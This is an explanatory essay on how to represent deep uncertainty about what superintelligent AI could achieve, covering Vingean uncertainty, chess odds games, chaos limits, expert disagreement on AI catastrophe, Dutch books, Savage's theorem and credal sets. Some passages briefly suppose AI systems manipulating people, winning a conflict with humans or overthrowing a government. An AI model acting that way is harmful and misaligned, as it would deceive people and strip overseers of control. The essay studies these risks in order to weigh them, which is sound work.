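# Representing deep uncertainty about what much smarter AI systems could achieve

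## What is uncertain about systems much smarter than us?

A capability forecast is a claim about whether, or by when, an artificial intelligence (AI) system will be able to achieve a stated result, such as breaking into a well-defended computer network or designing a new drug. Laboratories, funders and governments use these forecasts to decide how much to spend on making AI safe. The forecasts that matter most to these decisions concern superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best human experts in practically every field. Nobody has observed such a system, so nobody can count how often one succeeds. Some researchers still give a single probability, others prefer a set of probabilities, and others look for decision rules that penalize options whose probabilities are unknown. Which approach is suitable depends partly on what the uncertainty is about.

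### Three questions inside one forecast

The claim that "a superintelligent system could do X" involves three separate questions: whether X is possible at all, whether a given system could achieve it, and when. People with very different views of the claim may disagree about only one of them.

Physics limits what any machine can do, and *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) makes this case for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most mental work. However clever an AGI is, it must conserve energy, and no heat engine it designs can beat the Carnot efficiency, the largest share of heat that an engine working between two given temperatures can turn into work. Its power stations would therefore probably be of a type that people had at least considered. This argument is persuasive for power stations, but physical limits don't rule out the feats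 that worry governments, such as finding a flaw in widely used software or talking an official into a bad decision, because people already do both.

A particular system can also be unable to do something that is possible, or even ordinary. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, which are famous open questions in mathematics, but cannot do the work of Patel's video editor.

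The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) separates the question of when much more capable systems might arrive from whether they will. In April and May 2026, the institute asked its panel about a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mostly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% probability that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying the medians gives an approximate overall probability of 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050, compared with 80% before 2100.

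### Sure of the result, unsure of the moves

Anyone who could predict exactly where a chess computer would move could play as well as the computer by making the predicted moves. When an agent is smarter than the observer, the observer becomes less confident about its particular actions but more confident about where they will lead, so forecasting is still possible. This state of mind is called Vingean uncertainty, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who wrote about the difficulty of imagining minds greater than one's own.

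Suppose an observer plays chess against Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and assigns a probability to each of Deep Blue's legal moves at every turn. Even a beginner can make these probabilities match the long-run frequencies, for example by giving each move 5% when there are 20 legal moves. Now suppose a second player, RandomBlue, picks each move at random using the observer's probabilities. At every turn, the observer assigns the same probabilities to RandomBlue's next move as to Deep Blue's. Yet the observer should expect to lose to Deep Blue and has a good chance of beating RandomBlue.

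Deep Blue and RandomBlue make surprising moves for different reasons. Deep Blue plays the move its search rated highest, so if the move looks poor, the observer has probably missed something, whereas a poor-looking move from RandomBlue probably is poor. The observer's belief about who will win therefore depends on more than the move-by-move probabilities. A reasoner with unlimited computing power could work out how the game would end from each position, so its belief about who will win would have to follow from its probabilities for each move. *Belief in Intelligence* gives an everyday example of a passenger who cannot predict which way a friend will turn at each junction but can predict that the car will reach the airport.

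This confidence depends on the observer knowing the agent's goal and on the agent being able to achieve it. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives tic-tac-toe as a simple game where the second condition can fail, since even a perfect player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategies.

Greater intelligence can also fail when the stronger side starts with less. *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* describes games between the blogger titotal, whose chess rating is about 1100 (a master has about 2200), and Stockfish, an engine far stronger than any human. When Stockfish began without its queen, titotal lost only one game in ten. When it began without a rook, titotal needed about 50 games to win one. titotal concluded that a large enough imbalance of resources will always defeat intelligence, which matters if people hold nearly all the resources in a conflict with a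 cleverer machine.

Later results raised estimates of how large a handicap skill can overcome in chess, but did not refute the principle that some handicaps are too large. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes slow games, with prize money, between strong human players and a version of the Leela engine adapted to playing with missing pieces. Starting a rook down, the engine won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5. For decades, it had seemed obvious that a master with an extra rook would win. In fast games, a person now needs to be close to International Master strength just to break even against Leela without its queen. People misjudged how much skill could make up for, even though chess has fixed rules and both players can see the whole board.

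A novice cannot foresee which moves a chess program will make but, as Arbital notes, can be sure that it will not reach out and upset the board. There is no such assurance about a system that acts in the wider world, where nobody has a list of the possible actions. An 11th-century householder who wanted a cooler house, for example, would see the sense in running river water over the walls. A sketch of an air conditioner would not make sense to them, because they would lack the facts that explain why it works. Someone in that position may be right to expect a smarter agent to get the best result available to it, and still have little idea which results are available. For systems much smarter than people, most of the uncertainty is about which results are possible, and some of it concerns outcomes that nobody has yet conceived.

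### Limits on what any intelligence can predict

There is a serious argument that the range of open results is narrower than it looks. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, start from chaos, the property of systems in which small errors grow exponentially. If a measurement starts with error *e* and the error grows at rate *λ*, then after time *t* it has reached *e* × exp(*λt*). A forecast becomes useless when the error reaches some size *E*, which happens at time

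*T* = (1/*λ*) × ln(*E*/*e*).

How far ahead a chaotic system can be predicted grows only with the logarithm of measurement precision. If errors double every day, measuring a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by about ten days, and measuring a million times more precisely extends it by about twenty. Weather simulations already do worse than historical averages after roughly ten days. Perfect measurement would remove the limit, but Heisenberg's uncertainty principle rules it out, so a superintelligence's forecasts would also be tightly limited. Heninger and Johnson think the same may apply to people. Single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, and if some human behaviour is inherently unpredictable, people would be harder for a machine to manipulate. They treat whether the whole brain behaves this way as an open question.

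*Dual Computational Horizons* (2025) combines chaos with incompleteness, the result in logic that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. It concludes that, in general, no agent that reasons computably and predicts with finite precision can work out its own prediction limit, and that greater scale does not help.

Being unable to predict a system doesn't always prevent an agent from achieving its goals. People cannot forecast next month's weather, but they can build roofs that protect them from it. A good pinball player keeps the ball in positions where the next shot is controllable. An agent that can keep observing and correcting may even benefit from a system's sensitivity, because small pushes then have large effects, but it loses this advantage when it loses contact with the system or when others push back. An agent also doesn't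 need to be omniscient to be far more capable than we are. Millions of first-rate researchers working together at a hundred times human speed could not predict a storm far in advance, but they would outperform any institution that now exists. The chaos argument is a good reason to assign low probabilities to detailed, long-range prediction of unstable systems, but it gives little reason to doubt feats that need only a short horizon or repeated correction, such as manipulation, which humans manage well enough without precise forecasts of their victims' behavior.

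So we don't know how high the limit is in most domains. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) gives a fair summary: there is no reason to suppose that human intelligence is close to the limit, and little reason to suppose that the limit is far above it.

### How far informed people disagree

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November, Patel (2026) expected superintelligence by 2030 and thought 2027 plausible. Earlier in the year, Patel would have put it at least most of a decade away. The estimate changed mainly because of progress in mathematics, where AI went from adding four-digit numbers unreliably in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel argues that AI research resembles the parts of mathematics in which AI is strongest, because machines can check the results in both. The evidence about mathematics is strong, but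 extending it to every field of expertise depends on an argument about how AI research works. The estimate also shifted by years in three months, which suggests that the evidence constrains it only weakly.

*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) is a conversation with Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They disagreed about the probability of an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, that would produce systems more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil said 10–20% in the conversation, though Patel's summary gives around 20%. Kokotajlo's probability was above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano, an alignment researcher,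 gave a 1 in 3 chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government would arrive within a year if there were no slowdown.

Estimates of the probability of catastrophe differ much more. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, cites a 250-fold gap between a "skeptical" group, at 0.1%, and a "concerned" group, at 25%. The numbers come from *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, a study in which 11 people from each group read, argued and forecast for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The skeptics were mostly superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments, and the concerned group were specialists in the field. At the end, the median estimate was 0.12% among the skeptics and 20% among the concerned.

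The question behind the 250-fold figure counted a collapse from which humanity would not recover as well as extinction by 2100, though people often quote the figure as a gap about extinction alone. The organisers picked the participants because they disagreed, so the figure measures the distance between two camps, not the spread among informed people generally. In an earlier and larger tournament, the average estimates for extinction alone were 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, an eightfold gap (80,000 Hours, *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, 2024).

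More surprisingly, both camps expected AI to exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. They disagreed about how long AI would take to far surpass people in everything, whether killing every human would stay difficult even for an advanced system, what goals such systems would develop, and how well society would respond. The median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450 among the sceptics and 2045 among the concerned. Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and bring the camps' views closer together, but one of the best would close only about 5% of the gap. Unless a track record clearly favours one camp, decision-makers have to act while the disagreement lasts.

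### Beliefs, choices and a worked example

A credence is a degree of belief, and a precise credence is a single number between 0 and 1, such as 0.001 for the sceptics or 0.25 for the concerned. The expected value of an option is the average value of its outcomes, each weighted by its probability.

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished uncertainty that people can measure from uncertainty that they cannot. The modern terms are risk, where the probabilities are known, and ambiguity, where they are unknown or only partly known. Lohn illustrates the difference with a six-sided die. You have seen three faces, one with a star and two blank. Rolling a star would be a matter of risk if you had seen all six faces, but with three hidden it is a matter of ambiguity, because the chance of a star could be 1/6, 2/6, 3/6 or 4/6. You could go by the visible faces and report a precise credence of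 1/3, or you could keep all four possibilities as a credal set, which is a set of probability functions that together represent what someone believes. The smallest probability the set gives to a star, 1/6, is the lower probability, and the largest, 4/6, is the upper probability.

Uncertainty is deep when the probabilities, the right model or even the list of possible outcomes is unknown or disputed, as with a die that may not have six faces. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) places catastrophic AI risk in this category. Nuclear and aerospace engineers can specify in advance how their systems may fail, but nobody can do this for general-purpose AI, which works in open-ended settings. Experts also disagree about how to structure the risk scenarios and what numbers to put into them.

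These terms are for representing beliefs, which is a separate task from choosing actions, and people can agree on either while differing on the other. For example, one sceptic in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues held that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should draw the same policy response as a 25% chance. Conversely, two people with the same credal set may choose differently because one is more cautious.

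The later comparisons use an invented example. Let H be the event that within ten years an AI system can do something that existing defences do not stop. If H occurs, the loss is 100 units. A safety programme costs 4 units whether or not H occurs, and it halves the loss. The probability of H lies between 0.02 and 0.30, with a best guess of 0.10.

Capability forecasts can vary so widely because each one multiplies the probabilities given to three questions. Suppose the best guess is a 0.5 chance that the feat is possible, a 0.5 chance that some system could then achieve it, and a 0.4 chance that this happens within ten years, which gives 0.10 overall. A doubter who says 0.2, 0.25 and 0.4 gets 0.02, and a more worried person who says 0.75, 0.8 and 0.5 gets 0.30. The doubter and the worried person differ by less than a factor of four on each question, but their overall estimates differ by a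 factor of fifteen.

If *p* is the probability of H, the expected loss is 100*p* without the programme and 4 + 50*p* with it, counting the programme's cost. The programme's expected net gain is therefore 50*p* − 4.

| Probability of H | Expected loss without the programme | Expected loss with it, including cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2 | 5 | −3 |
| 0.08 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 10 | 9 | +1 |
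| 0.30 | 30 | 19 | +11 |

The break-even probability is 0.08. Someone who maximises expected value with a precise credence of 0.10 will pay for the programme, since 0.10 is just above break-even. Someone who holds the whole range from 0.02 to 0.30 has probabilities both above and below break-even, and needs a further rule to decide whether to pay.

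## Why give a single probability?

A single probability is enough to settle the choice about the safety programme. Anyone who thinks 0.10 is too high can name another number and see whether it falls below the break-even point of 0.08. A number can be useful even if it is partly a guess and, as critics say, nothing in the evidence favours 0.10 over 0.11. It is harder to show that a rational person must have a single probability. Of the two best-known attempts, one starts from bets and the other from preferences.

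### Bets that lose whatever happens

A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money however things turn out. In 1926 the philosopher Frank Ramsey remarked that a cunning bettor could make one against anybody whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability. The argument treats a credence as a fair price for a bet. If your credence in H is 0.10, you should be willing to buy or sell for £10 a bet that pays £100 if H occurs and nothing otherwise.

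Suppose a forecaster has a credence of 0.10 in H and 0.95 in not-H, so the two add up to 1.05 instead of 1.

| Bet | Price | Net result if H occurs | Net result if H does not occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| £100 if H occurs | £10 | +£90 | −£10 |
| £100 if H does not occur | £95 | −£95 | +£5 |
| Both bets | £105 | −£5 | −£5 |

If the credences added up to less than 1, the bookmaker would buy the bets instead of selling them. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse theorem in 1955, which says that if credences obey the probability axioms, no finite set of bets at the matching prices guarantees a loss.

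The forecaster could refuse to bet, or might never meet a clever bookmaker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* therefore favours treating the sure loss as a symptom of inconsistent valuations, a reading close to Ramsey's own. Selling the bet on H for £10 has the same results as buying the bet on not-H for £90. The forecaster accepts £90 as the fair price under one description and £95 under the other, which is a mistake even if nobody exploits it.

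Philosophers call credences that break the axioms incoherent. Someone who gives H a probability of 0.02 and someone who gives it 0.30 are both coherent, provided they give not-H 0.98 and 0.70, so the argument cannot tell them who is right. Whether it also condemns a person who has no single number depends on a premise that is easy to miss. Bradley (2012), in *Dutch Book Arguments and Imprecise Probabilities*, lists four conditions that together imply the theorem:

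- Dominance: a bet that pays at least as much as another in every case is at least as good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Package: if each bet in one set is at least as good as its counterpart in another, the whole set is too.
- Complementarity: for every bet at every price, one side must be at least as good as the other, so the bettor always has a side to take.

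Complementarity is the condition that rules out imprecision. Suppose each bet pays £100 if it wins. Someone whose credal set for H runs from 0.02 to 0.30 might pay up to £2 for the bet on H and up to £70 for the bet on not-H. Buying both costs £72 and returns £100, so they face no sure loss. At prices between £2 and £30 they will neither buy nor sell the bet on H, which Complementarity forbids. Because they refuse to buy the bet on H at £3, they would have to be willing to sell it at £3. Because they refuse to buy the bet on not-H at £71, they would have to be willing to sell it at £71. A bookmaker could then buy both bets from them for £74 and collect £100.

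Bradley objects that a person may refuse a bet because they have little evidence, rather than because they have good evidence that it will lose. This seems right, and without Complementarity, a Dutch book argument rules out incoherence but not imprecision.

### What Savage's theorem requires

In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage started from preferences instead of prices. In his framework, an act has an outcome in every possible state of the world. He set out conditions on a rational person's preferences among acts, two of which matter most here.

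Completeness means that, for any two acts, the person either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Under the sure-thing principle, if two acts have the same outcome when some event does not occur, the person's preference between them should not depend on what that outcome is. Suppose two designs for the safety programme differ only in how much they save if H occurs, and both cost 4 units if it does not. A funder who prefers the first design should still prefer it if that shared cost were 9 units.

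Savage also required transitivity and some more technical conditions. For instance, the event a person would rather bet on must not change with the size of the prize, and outcomes must keep the same order of value in every state. If someone's preferences meet all the conditions, there is exactly one probability function *p*, together with a utility function *u* (a numerical scale of value), such that the person always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. For an act *f* with finitely many possible outcomes, this is

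EU(*f*) = Σ *p*(*f* produces *x*) × *u*(*x*),

where the sum runs over the outcomes *x*.

So a person who has never thought about probability may still choose as if they had precise credences. The theorem provides a way to represent their preferences, but this representation need not describe what they believe. The probability function is unique only if we assume that an outcome has the same value in every state. Without that assumption, a funder with a credence of 0.10 in H could make exactly the same choices as one with a credence of 0.20 who gives outcomes half as much weight if H occurs and 1.125 times as much if it does not. Their choices would match because 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.10 and 0.80 × 1.125 = 0.90. *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism* (Christensen 2001) raises a related worry about Savage-style theorems and Dutch books. Both draw conclusions about belief from preferences, and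 it is not clear that preferences bear on what it is reasonable to believe.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) explains that if we drop completeness, there are many ways to fill in the missing preferences, each with its own probability function. Together these functions form a credal set. Some people with credal sets still rank every option, for example by comparing worst cases, but they generally break the sure-thing principle. Savage's theorem therefore excludes acting on imprecise beliefs only for someone who accepts both axioms. Completeness is the harder one to defend as a requirement of rationality. The philosopher Mark Kaplan argued that it is sometimes wrong even as an ideal, because a person with complete preferences may be claiming more than the evidence supports.

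### "You must choose anyway"

The usual defence of completeness is practical. A funder can turn down a bookmaker but cannot avoid the decision about the programme, because putting it off has the same effect as refusing to pay. Paying 4 units makes sense only if *p*, the probability of H, is at least 0.08, and refusing makes sense only if it is at most 0.08. More generally, the programme is worth buying at a price of *c* units if *c* is less than 50*p*, so a funder who would pay up to 5 units and no more is acting as if *p* were exactly 0.10. On this view everybody already has a precise credence, including people who decline to state it.

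The funder has to choose, but choosing one option doesn't mean they judged it to be better. Suppose the funder cannot rank paying against not paying, and tosses a coin. If they were exactly indifferent, cutting the price from 4 units to 3.9 would lead them to pay, since any saving breaks a tie. With a credal set from 0.02 to 0.30, the expected net gain ranges from −3 to +11 before the cut and from −2.9 to +11.1 after it, and the funder may be just as undecided as before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this insensitivity to small improvements to show that indecision and indifference differ even in behaviour.

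Bradley imagines making people bet at prices that treat every event as either certain or impossible. They would have to choose as if they were certain about everything, but nobody would conclude that they really were. Their bets would reflect the restrictions on their choices. A funder's decisions could likewise reflect having to act on a single threshold.

One person's choices may not even fit a single probability. A cautious funder who compares worst cases across the range from 0.02 to 0.30 would pay up to 15 units for the programme, as if H had a probability of 0.30. Offered a separate bet that pays £100 if H is true, with nothing else at stake, the same funder would pay only £2, as if the probability were 0.02. A defender of precision can call this pattern irrational because it conflicts with Savage's axioms taken together, but that objection rests on the axioms, not on the funder having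 to choose. Someone with a credal set who has to choose needs a decision rule, but having to choose doesn't rule out imprecision or incoherence.

### Saying 0.10 on weak evidence

Imprecise credences are appealing partly because a single probability, such as 0.10, looks the same whether it comes from years of study or from a guess. A forecaster who gives a single probability can still express the difference by saying how far new evidence would move it. The philosopher Brian Skyrms called a probability's resistance to such change its resilience. If you have seen a coin land heads in about half of a hundred tosses, one more head will hardly change your credence of 0.5 in heads. If your credence is 0.5 because you know nothing about the coin's bias, one head should change it much more.

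Suppose Ana and Ben both give H a probability of 0.10. Next year's best AI model will take a difficult hacking test, and both give the model a 0.2 chance of passing.

| | Credence in H now | If the model passes | If the model fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Ben | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.095 |

Each row is coherent because its two later credences, weighted by 0.2 and 0.8, average 0.10. If Ana and Ben must decide today, both pay for the programme, with an expected net gain of 1 unit. If they can wait for the test at no cost, Ana will pay only if the model passes, since her credence after a failure, 0.05, is below break-even. Her expected gain rises from 1 to 0.2 × 11 = 2.2 units, so seeing the result first is worth up to 1.2 units to her. Seeing it first is worth nothing to Ben, who will pay either way. Resilience therefore affects decisions about research and timing even though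 both forecasters report the same probability.

The resilience of a probability makes no difference when there is nothing left to learn before the decision. A person who maximises expected value is indifferent between betting on a coin known to be fair and one of unknown bias if both bets have a 0.5 probability of winning, no matter how much less resilient the second probability is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that one could invent a rule that gives extra weight to resilient probabilities, but that this would depart from orthodox theory as much as imprecise probabilities do.

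### When the mean is far above the median

A precise forecaster can also report a distribution over the parameters of a model. Suppose there are seven equally likely ways the world might be. H has a probability of 0.02 in five of them and 0.30 in the other two. The median is 0.02, but the mean is (5 × 0.02 + 2 × 0.30)/7 = 0.10. Without the programme, the expected loss is 100 times the probability of H, so it is 2 units in five of the worlds and 30 in the other two, an average of 10. A funder who used the median would expect to lose 2 units and would reject a programme that is worth buying.

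The difference is at the centre of a dispute over *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay for a contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic funder. The essay reports a survey of 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk. They gave probabilities for six steps leading from the invention of AGI to a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AGI, each assuming the earlier steps had happened. For each step, the essay picks one person's answer at random. It then multiplies the six answers, and repeats the whole process 5,000 times.

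About half of the resulting forecasts were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. The distribution is lopsided because each forecast is a product of probabilities, so one low answer makes it small however high the others are. For example, four steps at 60% and one at 10% give about 1.3%, and adding a sixth step at 100% leaves that unchanged. The essay's headline figure was 1.6%, the geometric mean of the odds. To calculate this, you convert each probability *p* to odds of *p*/(1 − *p*), multiply the *n* odds together, take the *n*th root and convert back to a probability.

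Readers correctly objected that this was the wrong average for making bets. The ordinary mean of the same forecasts was about 9.7%. If the loss from a catastrophe is fixed, the expected loss depends on this mean, as it did in the seven worlds. The geometric mean of the odds in that example would give about 0.046, which is also below the break-even point.

The essay presented 1.6% as a fall from 18.7%, the product of the average answers to the six steps. But those averages were also geometric means of odds. The ordinary averages multiply to about 9.7%, almost exactly the mean of the simulated forecasts. This is expected, because when steps are independent the mean of their product equals the product of their means. Allowing for uncertainty about each step lowered the median but did not reduce the mean.

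A second objection is that mixing respondents' answers at random treats a person's view of one step as unrelated to their view of the next. If one respondent gives every step 10% and another gives every step 99%, their overall forecasts are one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. Mixing their answers at random lowers the average to 2.6%, because most of the mixtures include several of the 10% answers. In the actual survey, the mean was about 17% when each person's answers were kept together, compared with 9.7% when they were mixed. *'Dissolving' AI Risk* acknowledges that its method is fragile when the steps are correlated.

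These objections weaken the essay's headline figure more than its practical advice. The essay argues that most safety work that was cost-effective before would remain so at 1.6%, and that funders should spend more on finding out whether the risk is high or low. In the seven-world example, a funder who learned the answer before deciding would fund the programme only in the two dangerous worlds. The expected gain would rise from 1 unit to 22/7, or about 3.1, so the information would be worth about 2.1 units, more than half the price of the programme.

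## What does a set of probabilities say that one number does not?

The mean of 0.10 in the seven-world example depended on the worlds being equally likely. A funder who accepts the list of worlds but has no grounds for weighting them can't calculate a mean, but still knows that H has a probability of 0.02 in some worlds and 0.30 in the others. A credal set represents this knowledge by keeping every probability function that fits the evidence, without weighting them.

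### How a credal set works

A probability function *p* assigns every event a number between 0 and 1, following the probability axioms. A credal set usually contains many such functions, so an event has a lower and an upper probability instead of a single one. The upper probability of an event is 1 minus the lower probability of its opposite. For example, if the probability of an event H ranges from 0.02 to 0.30, the probability of not-H ranges from 0.70 to 0.98.

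The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following the philosopher James Joyce, describes the set as a committee. Each member assigns a precise probability to every claim, and the committee as a whole represents one person's beliefs. When evidence arrives, any members who gave it zero probability leave the committee, and the rest update separately by the usual rule of conditional probability.

Take next year's hacking test again. Suppose all the members agree that the best model has a 0.6 chance of passing if H is going to occur and a 0.15 chance if it is not. After a pass, a member's new credence in H is

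*p*(H | pass) = 0.6 × *p*(H) / [0.6 × *p*(H) + 0.15 × (1 − *p*(H))].

| Credence in H now | If the model passes | If the model fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.075 | 0.010 |
| 0.10 | 0.308 | 0.050 |
| 0.30 | 0.632 | 0.168 |

A pass raises the whole range of probabilities, but the lowest is still just under the break-even point of 0.08, so paying for the safety programme is worthwhile under some of the probabilities but not all of them.

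Replacing the set with its range for each event loses information. Let A be the event that an AI system breaks into a certain bank's network, and B the event that it breaks in and nobody notices. Suppose the range is 0.05 to 0.30 for A and 0.02 to 0.20 for B. These ranges overlap, so on their own they allow B to be more likely than A. But B cannot happen without A, so every member of the set gives A at least as high a probability as B. A funder who could prevent either event at the same cost, and who would lose the same amount from each, can therefore choose to prevent A without settling on a probability for either.

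### A hidden number, or no number

A forecaster who answers "somewhere between 0.02 and 0.30" might have a precise credence that they can't identify, much as people have an exact weight without knowing what it is. Or they might have no precise credence for introspection to find. The philosopher Isaac Levi distinguished beliefs that are hard to elicit from beliefs that are indeterminate, and thought the indeterminate ones were the interesting case.

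Careful questioning can narrow a range that comes from poor introspection, but narrowing a range that reflects an indeterminate belief takes more evidence or better arguments. The distinction also affects which choices a person can defend. The cautious funder described earlier would price the programme as if H had a probability of 0.30 and a bet on H as if that probability were 0.02. At least one of these prices would be wrong if the funder had a hidden credence, but an indeterminate belief has no single probability that both prices must match.

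Some philosophers accept ranges only because human reasoning is limited. Miriam Schoenfield argues that evidence always supports a precise credence, but that people with limited computing power need not find it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this explains some imprecision but does not show that a perfect reasoner with poor evidence would have a precise credence. The reply seems right for H, because a faster mind would make fewer mistakes with the evidence we have but would still not have observed the systems being forecast.

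### Evidence that does not pick out a number

In arguing for indeterminate credences, Joyce distinguishes the balance of the evidence (how far it favours one side) from its weight (how much of it there is). The evidence about the much-tossed coin and the coin of unknown bias described earlier has the same balance, but there is more of it for the much-tossed coin. A forecaster with precise credences gives heads 0.5 in both cases, whereas one with a credal set can give heads the whole range from 0 to 1 for the coin of unknown bias.

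A precise forecaster can still express the difference through resilience, as Ana and Ben did, so the two coins don't settle whether one number is enough. Precise forecasters have more trouble explaining where a number should come from when the evidence is very thin. The philosopher Adam Elga imagines a stranger who takes three things out of a bag: a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. Nothing here suggests that the probability of the next object being toothpaste is 0.4 rather than 0.2.

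The traditional answer is the principle of indifference, which gives equal probabilities to possibilities that the evidence doesn't distinguish. But those probabilities depend on how we describe the possibilities. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, discusses a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to 2 metres. The chance that the next cube has a side of 1 metre or less is 1/2 if equal ranges of side length are equally likely, but 1/4 if equal ranges of face area are equally likely.

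The same thing can happen to a capability forecast. Suppose all you know is that an AI system will first achieve some feat between 5 and 20 years from now, with progress at a steady speed. If you spread your credence evenly over the years, the chance that it happens within 10 years is 5/15, or 1/3. You could instead spread your credence evenly over the speed, which lies between 1/20 and 1/5 of the total progress needed per year. Achieving the feat within 10 years takes a speed of at least 1/10, and such speeds make up two-thirds of the range, so the chance is 2/3.

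One response is to treat one description as basic. The evidence sometimes justifies this, but here nothing favours years over speeds. A credal set can include both answers and everything in between. Bradley shows that no single probability function can be unaffected by how outcomes are divided into categories, but some credal sets can be, and can still change in response to evidence.

The range can also be wide because the evidence conflicts, not only because there is little of it. Suppose one reliable witness says that a coin favours heads and an equally reliable one says that it favours tails. The range may then be wide, and more testimony of the same kind could leave it just as wide.

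Indeterminacy also explains why a small piece of evidence may fail to settle a close question. Suppose an adviser's credence that publishing a security technique would reduce risk overall runs from 0.45 to 0.65. Another competent reviewer then supports publication, which multiplies the odds for every probability in that range by 1.1. The new range is about 0.47 to 0.67, so the adviser still can't say whether publishing is more likely to help than not. An adviser with a single credence of exactly 0.5 would move to about 0.52 and favour publishing. It seems odd for one mild endorsement to decide a question with many large, conflicting considerations.

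### Are the endpoints any less arbitrary?

If the evidence doesn't favour 0.10 over 0.11, it may not favour a range ending at 0.30 over one ending at 0.31 either. Using a set of ranges raises the same problem, because the edges of that set need defending too. The philosopher Jon Williamson calls this an "uncertainty escalator" and argues that we should stop at a single probability.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the practical reply that a model should be only as complicated as its use requires. Someone calculating a cannonball's path can ignore the Moon's gravity, while someone predicting the tides has to include it but can ignore that of Venus. On this view, we should use sets of probabilities where a single number leaves out something important, but nothing more complicated than that. The edges of the range may also be vague, like the boundary of a heap of sand, in which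 case any exact endpoint is an approximation.

How much an arbitrary endpoint matters depends on how the funder uses the set. Moving the upper end from 0.30 to 0.31 makes no difference to a funder who asks only whether all the members favour the programme, because the range still contains the break-even point of 0.08. But the cautious funder who goes by the worst case would pay 15.5 units instead of 15. Moving the lower end from 0.07 to 0.09 would change even the first funder's answer, as it would for a precise forecaster who made the same move. So credal sets reduce the effect of arbitrary choices when the ends are far from any threshold, but they do not eliminate it.

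### Why not average the members?

A second objection accepts the set but puts weights on its members. If *μ*(*p*) is the weight on each function and the weights add up to 1, the average

*p\**(X) = Σ *μ*(*p*) × *p*(X)

is itself a probability function. Weights of 5/7 on 0.02 and 2/7 on 0.30 give 0.10 again. A person who decides by this average is an ordinary precise forecaster.

Finding the weights is difficult because evidence that doesn't support a particular credence in H may not support a particular weighting of credences either. Equal weights bring back the problem of years and speeds. People can choose weights by intuition, but intuitions about an unprecedented technology may be biased in ways nobody has been able to check.

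Averaging a set of opinions can also introduce one that was not in the set. Suppose one expert gives each of two events a probability of 1/3, another gives each of them 2/3, and both regard the events as independent. Averaging gives each event a probability of 1/2, so independence would require a probability of 1/4 that both occur. The experts' joint probabilities are 1/9 and 4/9, which average to 5/18, so the average treats the events as dependent. This is reasonable if you don't know which expert is right, because seeing one event occur should make you trust the expert who gave the higher probabilities more, and therefore make you expect the other event more. But this reasoning requires a credence about which expert is right, which a person with an indeterminate belief may not have.

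Still, the objection is right that a plain credal set treats 0.30 the same as 0.10, even if the forecaster finds 0.30 far-fetched. Some models therefore add information to the set. Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin include an index of reliability, and Aidan Lyon marks one probability as the best guess. These additions can be useful without turning the set into an average, but they need some justification of their own.

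### Building a set

One way to build a set is to collect the views of people who disagree, such as the doubter and the worried person whose answers gave the range for H. The quality of the set depends on which people are chosen, because adding one extreme forecaster can widen the range a great deal. Whoever builds the set therefore needs a reason for including each view.

A set of probabilities can also arise when the probability of each event is known precisely but the dependence between the events is not. Suppose two safeguards each have a 0.5 chance of failing, but nobody has tested them together. The chance that both fail could be anywhere from 0 to 0.5. A single answer of 0.25 would assume that the failures are independent, which would be dangerous if one trick could defeat both. In general, if the safeguards' chances of failing are *a* and *b*, the chance that both fail lies between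 max(0, *a* + *b* − 1) and min(*a*, *b*).

Where there are data, the imprecise beta model gives an explicit rule. Imagine a forecaster who starts with a credence of *γ* that a trial will succeed, and treats this opinion as worth *λ* earlier trials. After *k* successes in *n* trials, their credence in success on the next trial is

(*k* + *λγ*)/(*n* + *λ*).

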